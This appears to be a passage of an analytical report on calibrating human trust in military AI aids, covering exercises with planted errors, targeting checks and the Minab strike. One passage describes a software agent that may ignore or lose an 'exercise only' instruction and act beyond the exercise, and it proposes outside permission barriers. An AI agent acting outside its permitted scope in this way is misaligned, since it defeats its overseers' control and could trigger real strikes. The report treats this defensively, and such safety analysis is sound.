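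Another objection is that the displayed reason may not be the real one. This matters less to an officer checking one target than to someone deciding whether to trust the aid's next label. Suppose the aid points to launch tubes on a truck, but the model based its label on the muddy track where launchers usually appeared in its training images. If the officer looks and sees the tubes, she has good evidence about this truck even though the explanation is false. But the explanation would mislead someone judging the next label, because the model may also call a tractor on a muddy track a launcher. Testers can look for this fault by editing the tubes out of the image and checking whether the label stays the same, which would show that the tubes were not the reason.

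Each kind of transparency is therefore necessary for a different purpose. Without records, nobody can reliably establish what went wrong or who was responsible. An officer needs the source data whenever she has time to verify a target herself, as she does in nearly every planned strike. An account of the model's internal reasoning is more often optional, for example when a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile and the software has passed demanding tests. None of these features can correct an inaccurate aid, give an officer time to check or authority to refuse, or make an unlawful aim lawful.

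### When the best plan may be the hardest to explain

Transparency is hardest to provide for strategic advice. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that the most creative plans from advanced AI will also be the hardest for commanders to understand. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at the army's cyber command. They expect AI to find patterns people cannot see and, by playing against itself, to develop strategies free of human habits. Their best-known example is a move by the program AlphaGo, the 37th in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

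Hill and Blair doubt that explanations will help. A system could give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose the plan, which they compare to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders would then have to choose between acting on plans they do not understand and losing to an enemy who acts on such plans. They propose basing trust on results and on agreement between several independently developed AI systems. The commander would receive the plans the systems agree on, and people would investigate any disagreements.

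The proposal follows artillery practice, where a mission proceeds only when independent calculations of the firing data match. The comparison is useful but shows a weakness in the proposal. Two correct calculations will agree on how to hit the wrong place if both start from the wrong coordinates. Similarly, several AI systems that read the same outdated report about a building may all recommend striking it.

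Agreement among systems is more useful when their errors are independent. Suppose an aid proposes 100 plans that experienced officers consider reckless, of which 10 are brilliant and 90 are bad. Three other systems check them. Each approves 90% of the brilliant plans and 20% of the bad ones, and a plan goes forward only if all three approve it. If their errors are unrelated, about seven brilliant plans and one bad one go forward. If all three make the same errors, nine brilliant plans and 18 bad ones do. A commander could not tell from the agreement alone which situation she was in. Even systems from separate companies may be trained on much of the same text, so testers would have to measure how often they fail together.

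A tested record can replace an explanation where testers can collect many comparable cases with known results. Labelling vehicles meets that condition, and so does Go, because a program can play millions of games under fixed rules and learn who won each. War rarely meets it; Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* points out that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of an aid's campaign plans fail, a force would need about 30 comparable campaigns without a failure. It could simulate thousands of campaigns, but that record would be only as reliable as the simulation of the enemy.

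The record also has to cover more than the model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently in a hurried headquarters. For example, a planning system's wins in simulation would not show whether staff could recognise that the system's plan had started to fail.

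Hill and Blair's argument also relies heavily on the need for speed. They argue that more sceptical users are not the answer, because scepticism slows decisions, and cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated while they questioned the AI's logic. Hesitation can be fatal in missile defence, but a commander choosing a campaign plan often has days, and a delay may be worthwhile if it avoids a disastrous plan.

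Their opening example suggests a better approach. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant planned to march on Vicksburg without a secure supply line, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected the plan to fail. Sherman obeyed because he trusted Grant, and Vicksburg fell. But the plan, though unorthodox, could be explained, and Sherman understood it well enough to name its main danger.

A commander can ask for the same kind of understanding from software. She needs to know what must be true for the plan to work, such as how long the troops can live without resupply, which roads will stay open and how quickly the enemy can react. She doesn't need to know how the model found the plan. Her staff can check these claims against other sources, whether or not the model used the claims to find the plan. They can also agree in advance on what would show that the plan was failing. If a system cannot provide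 any conditions that people can check, and has no track record in comparable campaigns, a commander has no good reason to risk an army on its advice.

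## Building calibrated trust in exercises

Exercises are the safest place for officers to learn when an aid is likely to fail, because the organisers know the right answers and a wrong decision kills nobody. But an exercise that only gets people used to the software may make them trust it more without teaching them when they should. To calibrate trust, organisers have to score people's decisions with and without the aid, then show them the results.

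### Running the exercise

Suppose a headquarters wants to train its staff on the launcher aid. The organisers gather 800 drone clips of vehicles whose identity they know and divide them at random into four sets of 200, so the sets are about equally hard. At 72 seconds per clip, each set takes four hours.

The staff judges the first set without the aid but with its normal screens and networks, which the operators in DASH 3 did not have. The results show how much help the staff needs and which vehicles it tends to confuse.

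The organisers should then brief the staff on the aid's errors in each tested condition and name any condition nobody has tested. For example, the aid may have mislabelled one vehicle in 200 in clear air and 16 in 200 in dust, with no tests in snow. The briefing alone probably won't change much, as the skin-cancer experiment suggested.

The staff judges the second set with the aid, and the organisers plant errors in the aid's output. Some should be false alarms, such as a farm truck labelled as a launcher. Others should be misses, created by removing the aid's box from a plainly visible launcher. Without planted misses, the exercise cannot show whether people overlook what the aid does not flag.

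The best planted errors are mistakes the aid made in tests. Stadelmann argues that software fails differently from people, so an instructor who invents errors may prepare the staff for mistakes that the software rarely makes. A few planted errors should still match the staff's own mistakes from the first set. If several analysts mistook irrigation pipes for launch tubes, the organisers can have the aid make the same mistake on a new truck to see whether anyone still checks.

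The organisers also interrupt the data. They might freeze the video while the label stays on the screen, deliver a position report 40 minutes late or cut the connection. They then record whether anyone notices that the information is old and whether the staff can carry on by hand.

For each clip, everyone records a judgement before seeing the advice and another afterwards. The table shows what the combinations reveal.

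| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the officer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The officer resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the officer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The officer rejected a correction she needed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice may have reinforced the officer's mistake |

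Committing to an answer before seeing the aid's advice can make people rely on the aid less. To check for this, organisers can skip the initial question on a random half of the clips and see whether staff follow wrong advice more often there. If they do, the results from the other half overstate how well staff would reject wrong advice in operations, unless the headquarters also has them answer first there.

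In the review, the organisers reveal what each vehicle was and which errors they planted. They should spend as much time on right advice that people rejected as on wrong advice that they followed, since an officer who hears only about the aid's failures will learn to distrust it. Each person should also see their own results by condition, such as "You followed seven of nine wrong labels in dust", which is more useful than a lecture on automation bias.

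The staff then judges the third set with the aid to test whether the review helped. It judges the fourth set without the aid to measure how much of the improvement came from recognising vehicles better and how much from using the aid better.

Repeating the task without the aid also helps a force check whether its staff are losing skills. Pfaff cites a warning by John Zerilli and colleagues that people who rely on AI may lose skills they cannot easily regain. This is unlikely to happen within a few days, so a force should repeat the unaided test every few months. If a staff that once misjudged 20% of vehicles now misjudges 26%, it needs more practice by hand, or it will struggle when the connection fails.

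### Including the commander

The commander should take part in the exercise as the person who approves or refuses, working from the briefings the staff would normally give. A commander who only attends the review will not have seen the aid fail.

Suppose the staff accepts 150 right labels and 12 wrong ones and briefs them all as "launcher, confirmed". The commander asks to see the video for 30 of the 162. If the video always shows whether a label is right, picking 30 at random would expose about two of the wrong labels. A commander who asks about dust, old images and unusual vehicles should find more. With only 12 wrong labels, one commander's score depends mostly on luck, so a force should combine the results of several commanders before it judges whether their questions help.

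Organisers can also check whether operators' doubts reach the commander. They might ask one operator to report that a label looks wrong, then see whether the intelligence section passes the warning on and it is included in the briefing. If it isn't, more training for operators won't solve the problem.

### A scoring example

Suppose the aid makes 200 recommendations in the second set, 170 right and 30 wrong, including the planted errors. The third set has the same mix.

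| | Right advice rejected (of 170) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Wrong decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the aid | – | – | 40 (20%) |
| Following every recommendation | 0 | 30 | 30 (15%) |
| Staff with the aid, before the review | 20 | 12 | 32 (16%) |
| Staff with the aid, after the review | 7 | 6 | 13 (6.5%) |

Before the review, the staff did better with the aid than alone, but no better than if they had followed every recommendation. After the review, the staff made fewer than half as many wrong decisions as the aid.

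The calculation assumes that each decision has only two options, so an officer who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision. If a vehicle could be a launcher, a fuel tanker or a farm truck, she might correctly reject "launcher" and then wrongly choose "tanker". Organisers should therefore record her final decision as well as whether she followed the advice.

It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If every recommendation was to strike, and a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, following every recommendation gives a weighted error total of 30 × 9 = 270. The staff's total is 12 × 9 + 20 = 128 before the review and 6 × 9 + 7 = 61 after it. With those weights, the staff's checking was well worth having even before the review, although it led to slightly more wrong decisions than following the aid.

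The staff made 19 fewer errors after the review, 13 because they accepted more right advice and only six because they caught more wrong advice. The fall in wrong recommendations followed, from 12 to six, could plausibly be chance, because each set contained only 30 wrong recommendations. Organisers need around 60 to measure, within about 10 percentage points, how often people follow wrong advice. They could reach that number by combining results from several staffs.

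If the staff's errors without the aid fell from 40 in the first set to 38 in the fourth, most of the improvement probably came from using the aid better. If they fell to 20, much of it came from practice at recognising vehicles.

Planning problems rarely have a known right answer, so organisers need to score them differently. They can plant checkable flaws, such as a route that needs more fuel than the trucks carry, and count how many the staff finds. They can also follow Pfaff's advice to assess people and software together over repeated decisions. For example, they could close a bridge on the second day and time how long the staff keeps using a plan that depends on it. This measures whether the staff notices that a plan no longer makes sense, but not whether they chose the best plan.

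### When errors are rare

An accurate aid gives officers little chance to learn from its mistakes. If it is wrong 2% of the time, an officer who sees 100 recommendations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures and a 27% chance of seeing only one. An officer would need to see about 150 recommendations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Planting errors keeps people checking an aid that rarely fails. It is also the only practical way to measure whether they catch errors, because an aid with a 2% error rate would have to make 3,000 recommendations to produce 60 wrong ones.

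However, planting many errors can teach the staff to distrust the aid too much. Suppose the aid in the scoring example normally has a 2% error rate, so it made about four of the 30 errors itself and the organisers planted the other 26. The table shows what happens if the staff keeps rejecting right advice and following wrong advice at the same rates in operations.

| | Wrong decisions in the exercise (15% of advice wrong) | Wrong decisions in operations (2% of advice wrong) |
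|---|---|---|
| Following every recommendation | 15% | 2% |
| Staff before the review | 16% | 12.3% |
| Staff after the review | 6.5% | 4.4% |

The trained staff makes far fewer errors than the aid in the exercise but more than twice as many in operations. It still catches 80% of the wrong advice, but the aid now gives very little wrong advice, and the staff also rejects 4% of the right advice. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, a staff that catches 80% of the errors can improve on such an aid only if it rejects less than about 1.6% of the right advice.

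The answer changes again if a false strike counts nine times as much as a missed launcher. If the aid makes 1,000 recommendations to strike, following them all causes 20 false strikes, for a weighted error total of 180. The trained staff would allow four false strikes and miss about 40 launchers, for a total of 76. The untrained staff's total would be about 187, slightly worse than following every recommendation, so in this case the human check is worthwhile only if the staff are trained.

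People would probably relax when errors became rare and follow more of the aid's advice, both correct and incorrect. The exercise can measure the increase only if part of it runs at a realistic error rate.

A force can get most of the benefit of planted errors without the distrust by running two kinds of session. In a short drill, 15% or more of the recommendations are wrong, and the organisers tell everyone that they have added errors, but not where. A longer session then runs close to the aid's tested error rate, with a few errors planted at unexpected times. Afterwards, the organisers ask the officers how many of the aid's next 100 labels in operations they expect to be right. If they answer 80 when the tested figure is 98, the drill has damaged their trust and the review needs to repair it.

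The organisers should also put most planted errors in the conditions where the aid fails most often. Suppose it is wrong 0.5% of the time in clear air and 8% in dust, and a fifth of the footage is dusty. Its average error rate is then 2%, but four in five errors occur in dust, so about 21 of the 26 planted errors should too. Officers then learn to check labels in dust rather than doubt every label. The few errors in clear air also matter, because an enemy may find a disguise that works there.

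### Evidence that practice changes trust

A simulator study gives good evidence that people quickly adjust their trust in an aid based on what they see it do. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 hours of flight time, and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences in four missions of up to 15 minutes.

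In every mission, participants had to distinguish real targets from decoys among five radar contacts. A cockpit tablet showed a confidence score that combined sensor readings from the uncrewed aircraft, and participants were to treat any score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against each aircraft's readings. The researchers made some scores misleading and told participants the truth after each decision. All five recommendations were good in one mission and bad in another, and the other two missions had a mix.

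Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more contacts correctly when the advice was mostly good.

This shows that trust followed accuracy, but not that higher trust improved decisions. Trust ratings taken during the missions had no significant relationship with performance, although the paper's discussion claims one. Trust measured by questionnaire after each mission did correlate with how many contacts participants identified correctly (0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But by then participants knew how well they had done, and good advice would have raised both their performance and their trust, even if trust had no effect on their decisions.

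Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because it stayed high when a mission began with good advice and low when it began with bad advice. The evidence for this is weaker. According to the paper's text, one mixed mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and the other had three bad followed by two good. Even someone whose trust followed every success and failure perfectly would report higher average trust in the first of these. Comparing people's trust at the end of each mission would be a better test. The paper's table and text also give different sequences for two of the missions, and only those in the text fit the results.

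Organisers should vary when the first error appears, because anchoring would do most harm if every exercise began with a long run of successes. A run of ten correct suggestions may have anchored the radiologists in the breast-scan experiment. Scielzo and Lin suggest that trust reset at the start of each new mission. If so, staffs will need short refreshers even after a good exercise.

The researchers work for CAE USA, a training company that paid for the study. They looked for a sign of trust in the participants' heart rates, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the signal. The difference they found between moments that tested trust and the rest of the mission was statistically significant but very small, so recorded decisions remain a much better measure.

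A decision aid can also gain trust by agreeing with its user. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study of 263 civilians recruited online, none with medical training. Participants read descriptions of casualties and chose whom to treat first. They then rated their trust in software that had made either the same choice as they had or the opposite one in a similar case.

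The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the software had made the same choice as the participant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see an explanation, to find it behind a button or to get none. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the software, but their statistical results do not support this.

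Smith and colleagues measured only trust. They could not have scored the decisions, because their scenarios come from a research programme on problems with no right answer. Their result is still a good reason to plant errors that match the staff's own mistakes, since people will find those easiest to believe. They also cite a 2021 study by Mahmood and colleagues, in which people who took part in mock training of a model and saw its training data understood the model more accurately and felt more comfortable with it. The better understanding is promising, but the added comfort does not show that they caught more errors.

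No public trial appears to have randomly assigned military staffs to train with planted errors and then scored their decisions. Such a trial would be feasible but large. If the share of wrong advice that staffs follow typically varies by 12 percentage points from one staff to another, researchers would need about 23 staffs with the training and 23 without it to detect a 10-point improvement. A force could train all 46 in a random order and compare those that had finished with those still waiting, so every staff would eventually get the training. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for this training rests on related experiments and on each force's ability to tell from its scores whether the training is working.

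### What armed forces practised in 2026

Armed forces now use decision aids in some of their largest exercises. In May 2026, staff from every headquarters in Allied Command Operations, NATO's operational command, practised with the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System in an exercise called Steadfast Deterrence. The Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026) reports that all of these headquarters now use the system. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, said such exercises use AI to make leaders and staffs stronger, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *НАТО завершив навчання Steadfast Deterrence 2026* (2026).

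About 8,000 people took part in the larger Steadfast Duel in October, a simulated war that tested NATO's regional defence plans. Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa en el este* (2026) describes how Maven helped headquarters exchange information and build a shared picture of the fighting. A NATO team also used the exercise to study decision-making and how conflicts escalate. Staffs had already relied on Maven in the 2025 exercise, where it was the primary platform for integrating the fighting, according to NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency.

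NATO linked Steadfast Duel to Avenger Triad, an exercise led by the US Army in which 4,000 people directed a simulated war between more than 2.2 million friendly and enemy troops. Eurasia Review's *Exercise Avenger Triad 26 Enhances Security Along NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026) lists American, Polish, French and German-Dutch corps among the participants.

The US Army's III Armored Corps tried new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, which the army announced on 20 October. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) mentions the experiment but gives no results on plan quality or the staff's use of the tools.

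In July, the US Army also tested COA-GPT, experimental software that drafts courses of action, at Project Convergence in California. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries took part in the exercise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Leaders could direct the software by drawing on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In the announcement, the Army gives no figures for accuracy or trust, but it promises research into which new thinking skills planners will need.

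These accounts show that staffs are getting a lot of practice, but none gives figures for how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. The forces may be measuring this privately. If not, they are missing an easy opportunity, because the computer running a simulated war already records where every unit is. Organisers could compare those records with what the aid displayed and what each headquarters believed. NATO also uses exercises to certify headquarters, as it did with its supreme headquarters in Europe in 2025, and could make scored decisions part of certification.

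Many governments have already promised this general kind of training. More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls on them to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training should help people make judgements that fit the context and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

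Because the commitment also covers those who approve the use of AI, training only the operators does not fulfil it. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how to train anyone or how to tell whether the training worked. A government could give every officer a one-hour slide presentation and claim to have complied. If it had to publish how often trained staffs followed wrong advice in exercises, the public could judge whether the training had reduced automation bias.

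### What exercises cannot reproduce

Nobody dies if an officer approves the wrong target in an exercise. Real danger might make people more careful, or more willing to let the software decide. Organisers can reproduce some of the pressure with night shifts, heavy workloads and conflicting orders, but not the fear of killing a family or losing a unit.

People behave differently when they know that someone is scoring them and may have planted errors. They will probably check the aid's advice more than they would in the third month of a war, so an exercise is likely to underestimate automation bias. A staff that follows 20% of wrong advice in an exercise may follow a much larger share in operations.

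A real enemy will study the aid and look for ways to fool it. Organisers can approximate this by giving a red team, who play the enemy, a copy of the aid and a week to find disguises that defeat it. This is much better than a scripted enemy who parks launchers in the open. But the red team usually comes from the same armed forces as the staff and may think of the same tricks.

Exercises are also tidier than war because someone has to decide in advance what is true. Scripted evidence usually leads to an answer, whereas in war the decisive report may never arrive, and investigators may never establish who was in the truck. Participants in Scielzo and Lin's simulator learned the truth after every decision, which helps people learn but rarely happens in operations.

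AI may make exercise scripts even tidier. In September, NATO staff used an AI-enabled environment to develop exercise material, according to Eurasia Review. If a language model writes the enemy's plan and a similar model advises the staff, the advice may look better than it is because both models were trained on the same texts. Human experts should therefore write at least some of the enemy's moves, and organisers should compare how well the aid performs against human-written and AI-written moves.

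### Why exercise data must stay labelled

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise scenario beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command. According to Eurasia Review, checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, and the aircraft, which carried no nuclear weapons, returned.

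The same article gives a hypothetical example of how AI could cause a similar mistake. One AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. In the process, the exercise label disappears. An officer then sees three reports that agree, although all of them come from one invented event. If she approves the response without checking whether the strike happened, her approval does not protect against the mistake.

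The article recommends attaching a record of origin that stays with the data through every summary and export. Software agents should have only the permissions they need for the exercise, and these should expire when it ends. Writing "exercise only" in an agent's instructions is not enough, because the agent may ignore the instruction or lose it, so the systems that receive its requests have to refuse any that fall outside the exercise.

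Organisers can test these barriers as they test people. They might remove the label from a fictional report, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a real system, under supervision. They record what the systems blocked, what reached a person and how long it took to regain control. The controls only limit what the software can do outside the exercise, so organisers can still make the enemy and the scenario as difficult as they like. This is one reply to the objection that such controls make exercises slow and artificial.

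Marking planted errors also protects the aid's record. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations in operations and 20 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. Adding an exercise with 30 errors in 200 recommendations raises the rate to 50 / 1,200, or 4.2%. A commander might then withdraw a good aid because of errors that the organisers planted. Retraining the model on those clips could do worse damage by teaching it that a farm truck is a launcher. The organisers should therefore mark every planted error and restore the correct label before anyone reuses exercise data.

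## Using the aid in operations and correcting trust after failures

Tests and exercises show how far officers can trust an aid for particular tasks and conditions. To keep its use in operations within those limits, a force should state in writing what officers may use the aid for and in which conditions, what checks its output requires, and who may approve acting on it.

### Turning results into written permission

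The invented test did not rule out a false-alarm rate above the 1% limit for the launcher aid in clear air, dust or snow, so its results do not justify using the aid's labels as evidence for a strike in any weather. They may justify using the aid to search in clear air and dust, where a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. If a larger test then puts the rate in clear air below 1%, the permission might look like this.

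| Task | Conditions | Required check | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search road video for vehicles worth examining | Clear air or dust | An analyst judges each flagged vehicle from the video and samples the vehicles the aid did not flag | Senior analyst on shift |
| Use a launcher label as one piece of evidence for a strike | Clear air, with the tested cameras | An officer records her own view before seeing the label, then consults a recent second source | The commander who may order the strike |
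| Summarise supply reports | Any | A clerk compares the totals with the records | Logistics officer |
| Any use of launcher labels in snow | Not allowed until testers have enough cases | – | – |

Permission should also depend on who is using the aid. A force could allow a headquarters to use the aid's labels as evidence for strikes only after the headquarters has completed a scored exercise in which it followed no more than 20% of the aid's wrong advice. The written permission should name the software version and an expiry date. Any operator should be able to suspend the aid at once, but only the official who signed the permission should be able to restore it.

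### Letting confidence and risk tolerance set the checks

Always requiring a person to check everything can create a long queue. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect a war against a major power to produce thousands of targets a day. They propose a software controller that sets how much human checking each target gets, with a person always making the final decision to authorise fire.

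The controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100: the aid's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Each number is classed as low, moderate or high, and each of the nine combinations has a rule. People do the most checking when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and the least when both are high.

The categories overlap, an approach engineers call fuzzy logic. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum human involvement scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. The rule for moderate confidence and moderate tolerance calls for moderate involvement. If the other three call for minimum, maximum and moderate involvement, the result is

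0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, above 0.75 maximum, and anything between them moderate.

With maximum involvement, a person verifies every step. With minimum involvement, the software finds the target, matches it with a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and a person reviews the result only before authorising fire. Moderate involvement works the same way, except that a person also inspects any step where the confidence score or the estimate of danger fails a strict threshold.

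The proposal's main weakness is that it reduces checking where the aid is most confident, so it fails if high scores are wrong. In the invented test described earlier, if the controller exempted the top confidence band from early checks, 60 of the aid's 215 wrong labels would reach the authorising officer unexamined. The result would be far worse with the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence while it was right about 25% of the time.

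Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on partly hidden ones in winter. Their controller has no input for how unfamiliar an image is, but they designed it so engineers can add inputs. A measure of how closely an image resembles the training data would be a good candidate. The controller also can't help with targets the aid never detected. For those, Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts search samples of the sensor data without prompts from the aid.

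The paper suggests that a commander might turn up the dial when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. As with error limits, higher headquarters should set a maximum for each area in advance, so that nobody can turn the dial to "high" near a town. The paper presents a design without a trial and proposes experiments as the next step. A force should run those experiments with both well and badly calibrated scores.

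### When there is not enough time to check

A permission that requires a check is worthless if nobody has time to do the check. Suppose three officers share 60 recommendations an hour, which gives each officer three minutes per recommendation. If a real check takes ten minutes, because the officer has to open the video, find a second source and look at the surroundings, the three can check only 18 an hour, leaving 42 unchecked.

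If the other 42 were left to wait, the queue would hold 336 recommendations after an eight-hour shift, more than 18 hours of work, and most of the trucks would have moved. The headquarters can accept fewer recommendations, check only the riskiest ones or find seven more officers.

To compare these choices, suppose 18 of the 60 recommendations involve dust, old images or nearby houses, and that 20% of those are wrong, along with 2% of the other 42. That makes about 4.4 wrong recommendations an hour. A ten-minute check catches 80% of errors, and a three-minute look catches 30%.

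| What the headquarters does | Recommendations that go forward each hour | Wrong ones not caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three officers look at all 60 for three minutes each | 60, less those rejected | 3.1 |
| Three officers check a random 18 properly | 60, less those rejected | 3.4 |
| Three officers check the riskiest 18 properly | 60, less those rejected | 1.6 |
| Ten officers check all 60 properly | 60, less those rejected | 0.9 |
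| The headquarters accepts only a random 18 and checks them all | 18, less those rejected | 0.3 |

If every recommendation has to go forward, checking by risk is by far the best use of three officers. But about ten of the 42 unchecked recommendations in a 12-hour shift will still be wrong. That may be acceptable if the recommendation is to point another camera at a truck, but not if it is to strike. For strikes, a headquarters should find more staff or let unchecked recommendations lapse, even though letting them lapse means missing some real targets.

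Checking by risk also depends on the force knowing which recommendations are risky. If the enemy finds a disguise that works in clear air, the "safe" group will contain many errors that nobody looks for. The officers should therefore check a few randomly chosen recommendations from that group each hour.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two air-defence failures from long before today's AI aids show how a crew can go wrong when it has very little time to check. On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Brookings recounts that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and that the soldiers fired because they thought they were defending themselves.

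A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found several causes, including the way Patriot classified targets, the firing rules and the battery's autonomous operation. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had little independent information with which to question the system.

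In the other fatal case that Brookings describes, Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended firing. According to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

The US Army later required a person to decide when to fire at aircraft, but this rule might not have saved either jet. Crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do, and Patriot had misclassified the two jets as these types of missile. Rules like this one depend on the system's own classification, so they offer little protection when it is wrong.

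The US Navy's inquiry into the USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, supports only part of the account that is often given. In that account, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Rear Adm. William Fogarty led the inquiry.

The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so the crew had to identify it, and some of them reported a descending F-14 fighter transmitting a military code. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The inquiry concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

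The *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew misread or misreported correct data instead of rejecting a correct recommendation. More trust in the system would have helped only if it had led someone to recheck the altitude and the code.

### What is known about AI aids in the war with Iran

The deadliest known error of the 2026 war happened on its first day, 28 February, when two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

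The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Commercial satellite images support part of it, showing that walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring military base by about 2017, and that the school had a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018.

Most of the rest comes from unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation. They said the military's database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Before the war, staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

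The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but staff relied on it for a check it was not designed to make.

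CNN has made the more serious allegation that commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If so, someone had caught the error in time, and better software alone would not have prevented the strike.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also not publicly known whether Maven's software ranked the site or people chose it, whether anyone's screen showed the age of the record, or how long each reviewer spent on it. Outdated records can also cause disasters without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners, working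 partly from outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency.

The pace of the attack probably did more than the software to prevent a proper check. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, the officials said, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Yet 125 officers could have checked the whole list in one eight-hour shift, at an hour per target, which is a small effort for a war planned in advance. A recent image of the playground might have been enough to check this site properly.

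Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco record that Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The public evidence about Minab is consistent with that statement, but human approval did not protect the children there.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in another strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not a criminal conviction, but it holds the United States responsible for failing to verify the target, regardless of what its software did.

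The Pentagon's own report could settle some of the unknowns. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, although the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would seek to force its release. An amendment proposed by Representative Yassamin Ansari would go further and require a report on how the military used AI in all its strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June (Ansari, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

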